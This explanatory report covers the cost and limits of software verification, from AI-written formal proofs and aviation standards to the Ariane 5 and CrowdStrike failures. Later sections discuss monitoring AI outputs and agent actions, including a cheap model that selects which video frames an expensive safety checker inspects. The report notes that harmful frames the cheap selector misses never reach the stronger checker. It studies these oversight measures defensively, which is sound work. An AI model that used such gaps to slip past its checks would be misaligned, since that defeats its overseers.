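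The main theorem describes what a user can see. If the user types "echo hello world", the screen can show only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. This holds for any timing of events on eight processor cores, and after power failures. The proof covers the compiled kernel and several small programs that run on it, including the assembly code and the start-up code that seL4's proof leaves out.

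But the theorem covers only what the system must never do. A computer that printed nothing would also satisfy it, so the researchers ran the system to confirm that it does produce output. They have not proved that one program's secrets can't leak to another, which seL4's developers have proved for their kernel.

The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, or 240 lines for each line of code, compared with 27 for seL4. Lines of proof are no longer a good measure of human effort, because agents write them and Rocq checks them. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to plan the proofs but did not have to read them. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper, and they were closely involved in designing the intermediate specifications. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it.

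Agents may also reduce the work of repairing proofs. The researchers have moved the whole proof from Rocq to Lean, which would once have been a major project. A record comparable to seL4's would take several years of changes to xv6.

### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, applied agents to widely used libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watching for crashes. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to part of a library.

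Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude turned fuzz tests into proofs. A fuzz test covers only the inputs it runs, whereas the corresponding theorem requires the program to exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on every input under 64 MB.

Claude wrote no-crash proofs for 239 fuzz-test entry points in 123 libraries in a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, 2026), or about 750,000 lines per entry point, which is nearly four times the length of the original seL4 proof.

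The proofs are so long partly because they cover compiled programs, and a single line of C can become many machine instructions. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program with 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. Verifying the compiled program means that nobody has to rewrite the library in a language designed for verification or trust the compiler.

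Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory it has reserved, which can let an attacker take control of the program. Where Claude had to fix a bug before proving a program correct, the theorem holds only for the repaired version, so users of the old version remain at risk until they update.

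The project included two proofs of stronger properties. One shows that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the published standard. In the other, Claude proved that a new interpreter for part of the Python language matches a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. That description could itself be wrong, so the developers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases. OpenNET reports that the remaining differences, up to about 850, were known edge cases.

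The no-crash theorems guarantee much less than full correctness. A parser that returned an empty result for every file would satisfy them. Each theorem also covers only the code that its entry point can reach, so other functions in the same library may still have bugs. EconoTimes notes that Claude could not prove some entry points, and that Anthropic has published the specifications for those.

The theorems also assume that each program runs on a single thread, doing one thing at a time, and has a fixed amount of memory. They assume that it includes all its library code in one file and runs on a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most laptops and servers use x86 or Arm processors. The compiler produces different instructions for those processors, so the proofs do not carry over.

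*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete Linux program compiled for x86. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind. x86 is harder to model than RISC-V but much more common.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

The seL4 and OSS-Fuzz proofs establish different properties, so comparing the work they took does not directly show how much less work proofs now require. A proof in mathematics is a better comparison, because people had already started on the same task and estimated how long it would take.

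Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995, after a reviewer found a serious gap in an earlier version and Wiles spent a year repairing it. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began leading an effort to write a version that Lean could check. That effort was expected to take years, but Claude completed a Lean version in 11 days in 2026.

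Anthropic reports that dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. That is about 100,000 lines for every page of Wiles's paper on Fermat's Last Theorem, though many of those lines prove background results that Wiles could cite. The finished proof is more than five times as long as Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had done and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that records every theorem statement and the other theorems it depends on. They used this record to choose what to prove next and to find results they could reuse. A researcher gave them only occasional high-level instructions, such as which theorem to finish soon.

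The agents wrote about 6 billion tokens, or roughly 200,000 for each intermediate theorem. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, that would cost $150,000, not counting the text the agents read. Individuals can produce smaller proofs. In a separate experiment, researchers with three personal Claude subscriptions took three days to prove that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

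Lean accepted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and another program confirmed that its statement matches the one in Mathlib. The agents were following a proof that mathematicians already understood, and the theorem can be stated in one line. By contrast, someone verifying a new program usually has to write a long specification and find invariants that nobody has written down before.

### An overflow beneath a verified program

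A program can be unsafe to run even if Lean accepts a proof about it. A team of ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression program in Lean, and proved parts of it correct. One of the main theorems shows that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the program. The blog's author gave the code to a Claude agent, after removing the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not know about the proofs. The agent fuzzed the program for about 19 hours, with more than 105 million runs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find a buffer overflow in the runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on.

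To store n bytes of data, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes of memory. But it calculated this sum with 64-bit numbers, which wrap round to 0 at 2⁶⁴. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, then

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps round to 23

The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes and then allowed the program to read far more data into them. A 156-byte file could trigger the error if its stated size was 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 released by then.

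The agent also found that lean-zip would run out of memory and crash on a small file whose headers listed the size of its contents as several billion gigabytes. The bug was in the unverified code that reads those headers. Csmith's tests of CompCert similarly found errors in the unverified front end and none in the verified optimisation steps.

Developers can fix the second kind of gap by extending the proof to more of the program. The overflow in the Lean runtime is harder to rule out, because every proof about a Lean program assumes that the runtime works. A proof about the compiled program, as in the xv6 and OSS-Fuzz projects, also covers the runtime and any library code. seL4's developers spent about 2 person-years on a proof connecting their C code to the compiled kernel, so that they no longer had to trust the compiler.

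Even then, someone has to describe the hardware correctly. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the official model of RISC-V processors and found one bug in the model and another in the tool that translates it for Lean.

Developers who describe a system as "formally verified" may therefore mean very different things. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method but gains little confidence in a system from the label alone. A buyer needs to know which property the developers proved, for which parts of the system, and what they assumed about the rest.

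### Successful projects are easier to find

Case reports show how much effort finished proofs took, but not how likely a new project is to succeed. Developers usually choose programs they expect to be able to prove correct. seL4's designers kept the kernel small and mostly prevented interrupts from stopping it mid-task, partly to make verification easier. The OSS-Fuzz libraries came with tests that Claude could turn into specifications, but many programs have no comparable starting point.

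Abandoned projects are often described only briefly, in other people's papers. Klein and colleagues mention several in their review of earlier work. In the 1970s a team at UCLA spent five person-years on a secure version of Unix and finished 90% of the specification but only 20% of the proofs about the code. The changes that made verification feasible also made the kernel about ten times slower. A later team set out to verify Hyper-V, the Microsoft software that lets one computer run several operating systems. The team eventually gave up and demonstrated some of its methods on a small, simplified program instead.

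Leaving out failed projects makes proofs seem to take less work than they do. If each project takes five person-years and one in three succeeds, each finished proof requires 15 person-years of work on average, but a reader who sees only reports of the successes will plan for five.

Several of the recent reports also come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Anthropic sells access to Claude, and Theorem and Zellic offer verification services. Outsiders can recheck the proofs these companies publish, but must rely on the companies' own accounts of how long the work took and how many attempts failed.

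## Safety-critical industries and failures after a skipped check

The developers of seL4 chose to prove their kernel correct. Companies that make aircraft or medical devices have less choice about verification, because they cannot sell a product until a regulator accepts their evidence that it is safe. That evidence consists mostly of tests, reviews and records, and rarely includes a proof for all inputs. Regulators ask for more evidence when a failure could do more harm.

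### Aircraft software

DO-178C is the main standard for software on civil aircraft. According to the FAA's *AC 20-115D*, the standard sets objectives, describes activities that satisfy them, and lists the evidence a developer must produce. Engineers first work out the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft, which determines the software's level. The table combines figures from Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, and from its *DO-178C Guidance*.

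| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable failure rate per hour | Objectives | With independence | Code that the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 71 | 33 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 69 | 21 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 62 | 8 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | May exceed 10⁻⁵ | 26 | 5 | No minimum, but tests must cover every requirement |
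| E | None | No limit | 0 | 0 | None |

Independence means that the engineers who check a piece of work did not produce it, according to EE Journal (2007). Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but it requires independence for 12 more objectives.

*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) explains where the limit of one failure in a billion hours comes from. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years flies about 10 million hours in total. If each aircraft has 10 systems, and each system could fail catastrophically in 10 ways, there are 100 possible failures. If none of them should happen in the life of the fleet, each must be rarer than once in 100 × 10 million hours, or a billion hours.

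Testing cannot demonstrate such a rate, so DO-178C requires more evidence of correctness at the higher levels. The standard does not explain why this should make failures rarer. Rushby argues that the extra evidence raises the probability that the software has no dangerous faults.

### What the coverage rules test

Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that help an aircraft to stop after landing, and they must stay closed in the air. In simplified form, the software of an Airbus A320 in 1993 opened them if

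(left gear loaded and right gear loaded) or wheels spinning

Statement coverage requires a test in which the spoilers open. Decision coverage adds one in which they stay closed. The rule for level A, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests in which each condition changes the outcome by itself, as Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* explains. Four tests are enough here:

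| Test | Left gear loaded | Right gear loaded | Wheels spinning | Spoilers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Open |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Closed |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Closed |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Open |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the left gear, tests 1 and 3 only in the right gear, and tests 3 and 4 only in the wheels. Testing every combination would take eight tests instead of four. For a decision with 20 conditions, MC/DC may need as few as 21 tests, while testing every combination would take more than a million.

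Engineers have to write these tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests reach. Rushby points out that this exposes requirements that lack detail and code that no requirement calls for.

Checking software against its requirements does not expose a requirement that is wrong. In September 1993 a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw on its right gear, on a runway so wet that the wheels slid without spinning up. The left gear touched down about nine seconds later. Until then the software kept the spoilers closed, as its requirements specified. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. In most of the cases in Peter Ladkin's collection of computer-related airliner incidents, the software likewise followed an unsafe requirement.

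Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, wrote out the safety argument that DO-178C leaves unstated. They found that the argument relies fundamentally on a separate safety assessment and on the requirements for the whole system. Both therefore belong to the trusted base of any software that meets the standard.

Code coverage provides almost no evidence about a neural network's behaviour, which depends on its weights. The code that multiplies those weights has few branches, so a single input can execute nearly every line.

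### Planned changes to medical devices

In the United States, a manufacturer normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This is a heavy burden for devices that use machine learning, because developers may want to retrain the model every few months. In December 2022, Congress authorized the FDA to approve planned changes in advance. In December 2024, the agency published final guidance on such changes for devices that use AI.

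The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" with its original application. The plan describes the intended changes, the procedure for developing and testing each one, and the benefits and risks. For example, a company that sells software that detects strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new make of scanner. The plan could require the new version to detect more than 90% of strokes on scans the developers kept out of training, and to do no worse than the old version on other scanners.

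If an update passes, the company can release it without another application. If it fails, the company has to keep the old version. Any change outside the plan falls under the normal rule. The plan avoids repeated reviews by the regulator, but the company still has to verify every update. If the test set contains 200 strokes, the new version must find at least 188 to show with 95% confidence that it detects more than 90%.

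The result applies only to patients and scanners like those in the test set. The FDA does not ask for a bound on the reachable parameter set, which would be infeasible to obtain for most medical imaging models.

### Verification's share of the effort

Avionics engineers and tool vendors often put verification at half or more of the cost of the most critical software, but no representative survey supports a precise number. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks recommended setting aside half of the schedule for testing ordinary software, so a share this large isn't unique to avionics.

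Arnaud Dupuy and Nancy Leveson applied modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) to the attitude control software of a scientific satellite and reported in 2000 that it took about 40% of the total testing time. The tests added to achieve this coverage found important errors that functional testing had missed.

Chip design has survey data on verification, probably because mistakes in a manufactured chip are so expensive to correct. In Wilson Research Group surveys, engineers around the world estimated that verification took an average of 57% of project time in 2014 and 55% in 2016. The sponsor, Mentor Graphics, sold verification tools. Even with verification, only 14% of projects in the 2024 survey produced a chip that worked well enough the first time to avoid another round of manufacturing.

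A share of 55% means that verification takes about 1.2 times as long as everything else in the project. The two original seL4 proofs took five times as long as designing, writing and testing the kernel, so their share was 83%. The surveys measure how much time chip companies choose to spend on verification, which may be more or less than their products need.

### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up on 4 June 1996, 39 seconds after its main engine started. In *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board traced the accident to software reused from Ariane 4.

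Two identical units measured the rocket's orientation and movement, with one on standby in case the other failed. Before launch, their software calculated which way was up and which was north. On Ariane 4, this alignment function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that controllers could restart an interrupted countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They used this feature once, in 1989. It had no purpose on Ariane 5, but the developers kept it so that both rockets would have the same software.

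The alignment function converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number exceeded that limit and the conversion failed.

The developers had found seven variables that might cause this kind of error but protected only four, partly to keep the processor's workload below a target of 80% and partly because they believed that the other three could never grow too large. That was true on Ariane 4. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification, and the Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables.

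The units detected the failed conversion. Their specification required a unit to shut down after any error, because the designers had in mind random hardware faults, after which the other unit could take over. The standby unit shut down first, and the active one followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The rocket's main computer then read an error report as flight data and swivelled the engines to correct a deviation that had not happened.

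At least one check was clearly skipped. The supplier could have placed a unit on a turntable and fed it artificial acceleration signals that matched the planned flight. The Board concluded that this test would have exposed the fault. The project had also planned to connect the real units to a simulation of the whole flight, but decided in 1992 to use software models of them instead. Furniss reports that the project manager for the satellites on board said management had refused to approve a system test. It is harder to say whether the missing protection counts as a skipped check, because the developers had analysed all seven variables, but for a different rocket.

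Protecting a conversion takes two comparisons. The units worked in one-millisecond cycles, so if protecting each of the three remaining variables had taken two microseconds, protecting all three in every cycle would have used 0.6% of the processor's time. The system test would have cost far more. The Board gives no price, but calls the more accurate of two possible set-ups "quite expensive".

The rocket carried four scientific satellites worth more than $500 million, according to Furniss. ESA's *Qualification of Ariane-5 plan of action for a resumption of flights* (1996) estimated the failure's other costs at 288 million ECU, roughly $360 million. By December ESA expected to spend an additional 313 million ECU to finish qualifying the rocket, though that work included improvements unrelated to the failure.

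De Dalmau and Gigou describe the repairs in *Ariane-5*. Engineers set the alignment function to switch off after lift-off and changed the error handling so that a unit would keep its last valid values instead of stopping its output. They also connected a real unit's processor to the flight simulation.

### CrowdStrike

Falcon, a security product from CrowdStrike, monitors computers for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, where an error can crash the whole machine. Between software releases, CrowdStrike sends out small files of patterns, which an interpreter inside Falcon compares with activity on the computer.

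CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes how one of these files caused a worldwide outage. In February 2024 the company introduced a type of pattern with 21 fields, but its code supplied the interpreter with only 20 inputs. This did no harm at first because the tests and the earliest patterns all had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the interpreter never tried to read the missing input. On 19 July the company released a pattern that required a particular value in that field. The interpreter tried to read a 21st entry from a list of 20, and Windows crashed.

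A program called the Content Validator had checked and approved the file. The validator was unsound because it assumed that the interpreter would receive 21 inputs, which did not match the actual software. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* quotes the company's first review, which listed "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator" among the reasons for releasing the file.

Other checks were missing. The build process did not compare the two field counts, and the interpreter did not check whether an entry existed before reading it. The company did not run each new file in the real interpreter before release or send it to a small group of customers first. Any one of these checks would probably have prevented the outage or kept it small, even with the faulty validator.

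Some of the missing checks took little work. CrowdStrike's engineers wrote the check that compares field counts on the day of the outage and had it in use eight days later, and they added the check in the interpreter on 25 July. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices. The insurer Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies alone lost $5.4 billion (Axios, *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage*, 2024). Delta Air Lines estimated its own loss at $500 million, according to Fortune (2024), and Parametrix's total probably includes part of that.

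Comparing one skipped check with the large loss that followed makes verification look more worthwhile than it is, because nobody knew beforehand which check would matter. A fairer comparison includes the work of doing every check of the same kind. Even that was little work in these two cases. Ariane's developers had only three variables left to protect, and CrowdStrike compared the field counts for all its pattern types at once and found no other mismatch. But software can fail in many other ways, and most are harder to rule out. A budget also has to account for how likely each loss is.

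### Redundancy

Some designs aim to keep a system safe even when one of its components is wrong. If such a design works, developers might be able to leave that component unverified.

Redundancy is the most familiar way to catch computing errors. Aircraft computers suffer random hardware faults about once in 10,000 to 100,000 hours, and checks within a single computer detect only about 95% of them, according to *Verifiable Computing in Avionics for Assuring Computer-Integrity without Replication* (Reinhart, Luettig and colleagues, 2023). A computer with one fault every 20,000 hours would have an undetected fault every 400,000 hours, which is 2,500 times too often for a system whose failure could be catastrophic. Manufacturers therefore run two or more computers in parallel and compare their outputs.

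This method verifies a computation by repeating it, which at least doubles the hardware and requires engineers to keep the computers synchronised. It works against random faults, but computers running identical programs make the same mistakes, as Ariane 5's two units did. Knight and Leveson found that separately written versions also tend to fail together.

Reinhart and colleagues built a laboratory model of an aircraft's pitch control in which a single computer sends a cryptographic proof with every output. The component that moves the control surface checks the proof before acting. Such proofs might one day replace the duplicate computer, but they would not catch a design error in the control program.

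### Staged release

CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, but the file still crashed 8.5 million computers. If the company had first sent it to 1% of those machines and waited for the results, about 85,000 would have crashed. The company now releases pattern files in stages and collects data from each group before moving to the next. As a result, most customers wait longer for protection against new attacks.

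A staged release uses the first customers to test the software, and it finds faults that appear quickly and often. If a fault crashes one machine in a million, the chance of seeing it among 85,000 machines is about 8%. Some faults stay hidden until conditions change. Customers' computers ran Falcon with a missing input for months before any pattern needed that input, so releasing that version of Falcon in stages would not have revealed the problem.

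A staged rollout also depends on early failures being tolerable and reversible. Office computers can usually be restored after a failure, but a rocket cannot be launched in increments, and no regulator would let an airline test a flight control system on a small group of passengers first.

### A simple monitor around a complex controller

*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes a design called Simplex, which provides a better case for leaving a component unverified. A complex controller normally operates the machine. A runtime monitor repeatedly checks whether a much simpler controller could still keep the machine safe, and switches to that controller while it still can.

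Suppose a neural network drives a vehicle towards a stationary barrier, and the fallback is to brake at a rate b of 5 metres per second squared. From speed v, the vehicle needs a distance of v²/2b to stop, which is 40 metres at 20 metres per second. The monitor checks the distance every τ = 0.1 seconds. Between two checks the network might do the worst possible thing and accelerate, at a rate a of up to 2 metres per second squared. The monitor therefore leaves the network in control only if the distance to the barrier is at least

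vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/2b

The first two terms add up to the greatest distance the vehicle could travel before the next check, and the last is the distance it would then need to stop. At 20 metres per second, the total is 2 + 0.01 + 40.8, or about 42.8 metres.

The safety proof holds whatever the network does, and it uses the invariant that the vehicle has enough room to brake. If the vehicle has enough room at the start, and the monitor leaves the network in control, the formula guarantees that it will still have enough at the next check. If the distance is then too short for another 0.1 seconds of driving, the monitor brakes immediately and the vehicle stops in time.

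The monitor performs about a dozen arithmetic operations ten times a second, while the network may perform billions. Lost performance is a more significant drawback than the extra computation. In the example, the monitor intervenes 2.8 metres earlier than necessary. If the road might be wet, engineers can guarantee a braking rate of only 3 metres per second squared, so the monitor has to intervene at 70 metres, which is often much too soon on a dry road.

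Engineers still have to build and verify the monitor and the fallback. At seL4's cost of $362 per line, writing and proving 2,000 lines would cost about $720,000. At the same rate, a complex controller with a million lines would cost $362 million, assuming the proof could be completed. AI agents have since made proofs cheaper, but the smaller program would still need far less work.

The proof also assumes that the brakes work, that the checks happen on time and that the measured distance is right. If a second neural network estimates the distance from camera images, the guarantee depends on that network, which is again hard to verify. The proof assumes a stationary barrier too, so it does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road.

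Some machines, such as aircraft, have no simple safe state because they can't just stop the way a car can. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a secondary one based on the older Boeing 747's control laws. On F-16 fighters, the unverified controller is a human pilot. Since 2014 the US Air Force has used a system that predicts when an F-16 is about to hit the ground, takes over, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it up.

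Ariane 5's error handling resembled this design, but its fallback was unsuitable. When the software detected the error, it shut down an otherwise working unit that nobody could restart in flight.

Redundancy, staged release and runtime monitors all leave something to verify. Redundant computers need a reliable way to compare their outputs and reason to believe they will not fail together. A staged release needs data that would reveal a fault and a way to undo the update. A monitor needs a fallback that works from any state in which the monitor might trigger it. Developers can therefore leave a complex component unverified, sometimes saving a great deal of work, but they must still verify the smaller parts that keep the system safe when that component fails.

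### What accidents can show

An accident investigation can establish in great detail what went wrong. The Ariane Board recovered both units from a swamp, read their memories and reproduced the failure in a simulation with the actual trajectory. It could therefore conclude with confidence that a particular test would have revealed the fault.

But investigations provide little evidence of how often a skipped check leads to an accident. Ariane 4 flew with the same unprotected conversion and never had this failure. Nobody would have investigated the decision to leave the conversion unprotected if the developers had not reused the software.

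Suppose 1,000 projects skip a certain check and four of them have accidents. If another 1,000 projects carry out the check and one has an accident, skipping it quadruples the risk. If four projects in the second group have accidents, the check makes no difference. The reports on the four accidents in the first group might be identical in both cases.

Between 1985 and 1987, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reported in 1993 that one of the software faults responsible was also in the machine's predecessor, the Therac-20. The Therac-20 had separate protective circuits, so the fault only blew fuses. The manufacturer left those circuits out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software instead.

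Successful checks are also easy to overlook, because the problems they catch don't lead to accident reports. The Ariane Board noted that reviews in a programme of Ariane's size resolve thousands of problems.

Aviation's overall record is better evidence than individual accidents, because it includes the flights on which nothing went wrong. Rushby wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to a software error. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software that followed its requirements repeatedly pushed each plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor.

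A good record does not show how much DO-178C contributed to it. Rushby also mentions the industry's experience, its caution about new designs and its thorough investigation of incidents. Andy German used tools to analyse aircraft software without running it, and found no significant difference in anomaly rates between levels A and B, although level A requires more independent checking.

The evidence for formal proof is no stronger in this respect. In *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020) surveyed 216 practitioners and researchers and found growing interest in using formal methods. But after reviewing earlier work, they write that strong evidence of the methods' usefulness is scarce and largely anecdotal, and that few studies compare projects.

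## How much of a machine learning safety budget verification should get

Accident records do not show how much harm each dollar of verification prevents, so people who set safety budgets have to rely on estimates, simple models and expert judgement. The budget for a machine learning system has to cover both ordinary software and trained models. AI agents have made it much cheaper to prove ordinary software correct, but developers can usually prove very little about trained models.

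### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth doing if

p × d × L > C

Here p is the chance that the product has a fault, d is the chance that the check would find it, L is the loss that finding it would prevent, and C is the cost of the check. Suppose the makers of an infusion pump have $50,000 left and are considering three checks.

| Check | Cost | Chance of a fault | Chance of finding it | Loss prevented | Expected saving |
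|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that the dose limiter works | $40,000 | 2% | 95% | $10 million | $190,000 |
| Review of the update code | $10,000 | 5% | 40% | $2 million | $40,000 |
| More tests of the display | $10,000 | 20% | 50% | $50,000 | $5,000 |

The proof and the review each save at least four times what they cost, so the makers should spend the $50,000 on those two. The display is the part most likely to have a fault, but testing it further would cost more than it saves.

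A real team would struggle to fill in this table. The proof is worth its cost only if more than about 1 in 240 dose limiters has a fault. To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower, the team would have to verify 750 comparable limiters without finding a fault (by the rule of three), at a cost of $30 million. A team that has never verified anything has no record from which to estimate the fault rate.

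The formula undervalues the first few checks because their results also help the team decide whether to continue. If the team finds two serious faults while doing the first three proofs, the estimate of 2% was probably far too low. The old fault rate may also no longer apply when developers switch to a new AI model for writing code.

The chance of finding a fault is also hard to estimate. Developers can plant known errors and count how many the check catches, as Zhang and colleagues did with 42 errors in GPU kernels, but natural faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

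The formula also fails for irreversible losses. It gives a 1% chance of losing $100 million the same weight as a certain loss of $1 million. That is reasonable for a company that can absorb the larger loss, but not if the loss would bankrupt the company or kill people. Suppose each release carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a disaster. Over 500 releases, the chance of at least one is 39%, and the profits from earlier releases cannot undo the disaster.

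Aviation regulators limit the probability of a catastrophic failure, for example to one in a billion flight hours, and manufacturers have to meet the limit regardless of the expected saving. Treating the loss as infinite would justify spending any amount on any check that might find a fault.

### What cheaper generation does to the budget

AI systems can produce code, reports and research ideas at a falling cost, but someone still has to check them. If generating one result costs g and verifying it costs v, a budget B pays for

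n = B / (g + v)

verified results. The table shows what happens with a budget of 1,000.

| | Cost of generating | Cost of verifying | Verified results |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1 | 9 | 100 |
| Generation costs half as much | 0.5 | 9 | 105 |
| Generation is free | 0 | 9 | 111 |
| Verification costs half as much | 1 | 4.5 | 182 |

Verification takes 90% of the budget at first and all of it once generation is free. Its share may therefore rise only because generation has become cheaper, even if the developers are no more careful.

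A better generator can still help a lot if more of its results are right. Suppose each result costs 1 unit to generate and 9 to check. If 5% of results pass the check, each correct one costs 10/0.05 = 200 units. If the developers spend three times as much on generation and this doubles the success rate to 10%, each correct result costs 12/0.10 = 120 units.

The formula also assumes the verifier makes no mistakes. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyses AI systems that generate candidate discoveries, keep those that a verifier accepts, and train on them. Suppose a system generates 1,000 candidates, 100 of them new and correct and 900 wrong. A verifier that accepts every correct result and 2% of the wrong ones lets through 100 discoveries and 18 errors. Later, after the system has made the easy discoveries, perhaps only 10 of the 1,000 are new and correct, 90 repeat earlier results,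 and 900 are wrong. The same verifier still accepts 18 errors, but only 10 new discoveries.

To keep errors in the minority, the verifier would have to accept fewer than 10 of every 900 wrong results, or about 1.1%. So a verifier that was good enough at the start can become inadequate without changing, and training on the wrong results it accepts may make later candidates worse. Avestimehr and colleagues note that systems that search for formal proofs come close to perfect verification because a proof checker mechanically rejects invalid results, but most research ideas have no such checker.

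### Checking only part of the work

Reviewers who cannot check everything often check a sample. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how much confidence a sample check justifies in an AI-written report of n claims. In one of their examples, the report is equally likely to be entirely correct or to contain exactly two false claims. The reviewer checks b claims at random and passes the report if all of them are true.

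A report with two false claims passes only if both are among the claims that the reviewer skips. The probability of this is

q = (n − b)(n − b − 1) / (n(n − 1))

By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a report is entirely correct, given that it passed, is 1/(1 + q), where q is the chance that a report with errors passes. If the reviewer checks 5 claims out of 10, q is 20/90, or 0.22, and the chance that the report is correct is 82%. If the reviewer checks 5 out of 80, q is 0.88 and that chance is 53%, hardly better than the 50% before the check.

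| Required chance that the report is correct | Checks for 10 claims | Checks for 80 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 40 |
| 90% | 7 | 53 |
| 99% | 9 | 72 |

How much confidence a reviewer needs depends on what is at stake. If accepting a correct report brings a gain V and accepting a faulty one causes a loss L, accepting is worthwhile only if the chance that the report is correct is at least

L / (V + L)

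The threshold is 80% if the loss is four times the gain, and 99% if the loss is 99 times the gain. At the 99% threshold, the reviewer has to check 72 of the 80 claims, so sampling saves little work on long reports in safety-critical uses.

Adding true claims to a faulty report also makes it more likely to pass. A reviewer who checks five claims per report passes 61% of reports with 10 claims and 94% of reports with 80, although the same number are faulty. Limiting the length of AI-written reports may therefore be an easy way to catch more faulty ones with the same checking budget.

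Bańka and Chudziak confirmed these figures on sets of claims that fact-checkers had already labelled. Their experiment used the labels as a perfect checker, so it did not test how real reviewers perform. The result also depends on errors being rare. If a fifth of the claims are false regardless of a report's length, the chance that a report is correct once it passes five checks falls only from 82% to 76% as reports get longer. Sampling is least informative for long work with very few mistakes, which is what a good AI system is likely to produce.

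Targeting checks at selected outputs can save far more computation than checking outputs at random. In *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied a system that shows each short piece of video as soon as it is ready, so nobody can withdraw a harmful scene after it appears. An accurate model can judge each piece before release, but it takes a lot of computation. They also trained a small model that uses the generator's internal state to select which pieces the accurate model should check.

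| Method | Harmful frames shown, out of 81 | Frames checked per harmless video |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 46.25 | 0 |
| Expensive model on every piece | 0.91 | 80.1 |
| Expensive model where the cheap model raises an alarm | 2.35 | 5.3 |
| Expensive model on random pieces, at the same cost | 37.20 | About 5 |

Using a cheap model to choose which frames the expensive model checks removed 95% of the harmful frames with a fifteenth of the checking. But harmful frames that the cheap model misses never reach the expensive one, so the combination cannot be safer than checking every frame with the expensive model. If the potential loss is as serious as an aircraft crash, the additional harmful frames missed could matter more than the saving.

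### Checking agents while they act

Checking an AI agent's actions adds computation to every task. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how much, using two small open models that handled simulated requests from airline and retail customers. In the simplest design, the agent's actions took effect immediately. In the most protected design, the same model planned, proposed an action and then checked it against the company's rules. If the check failed, the agent could revise its proposal.

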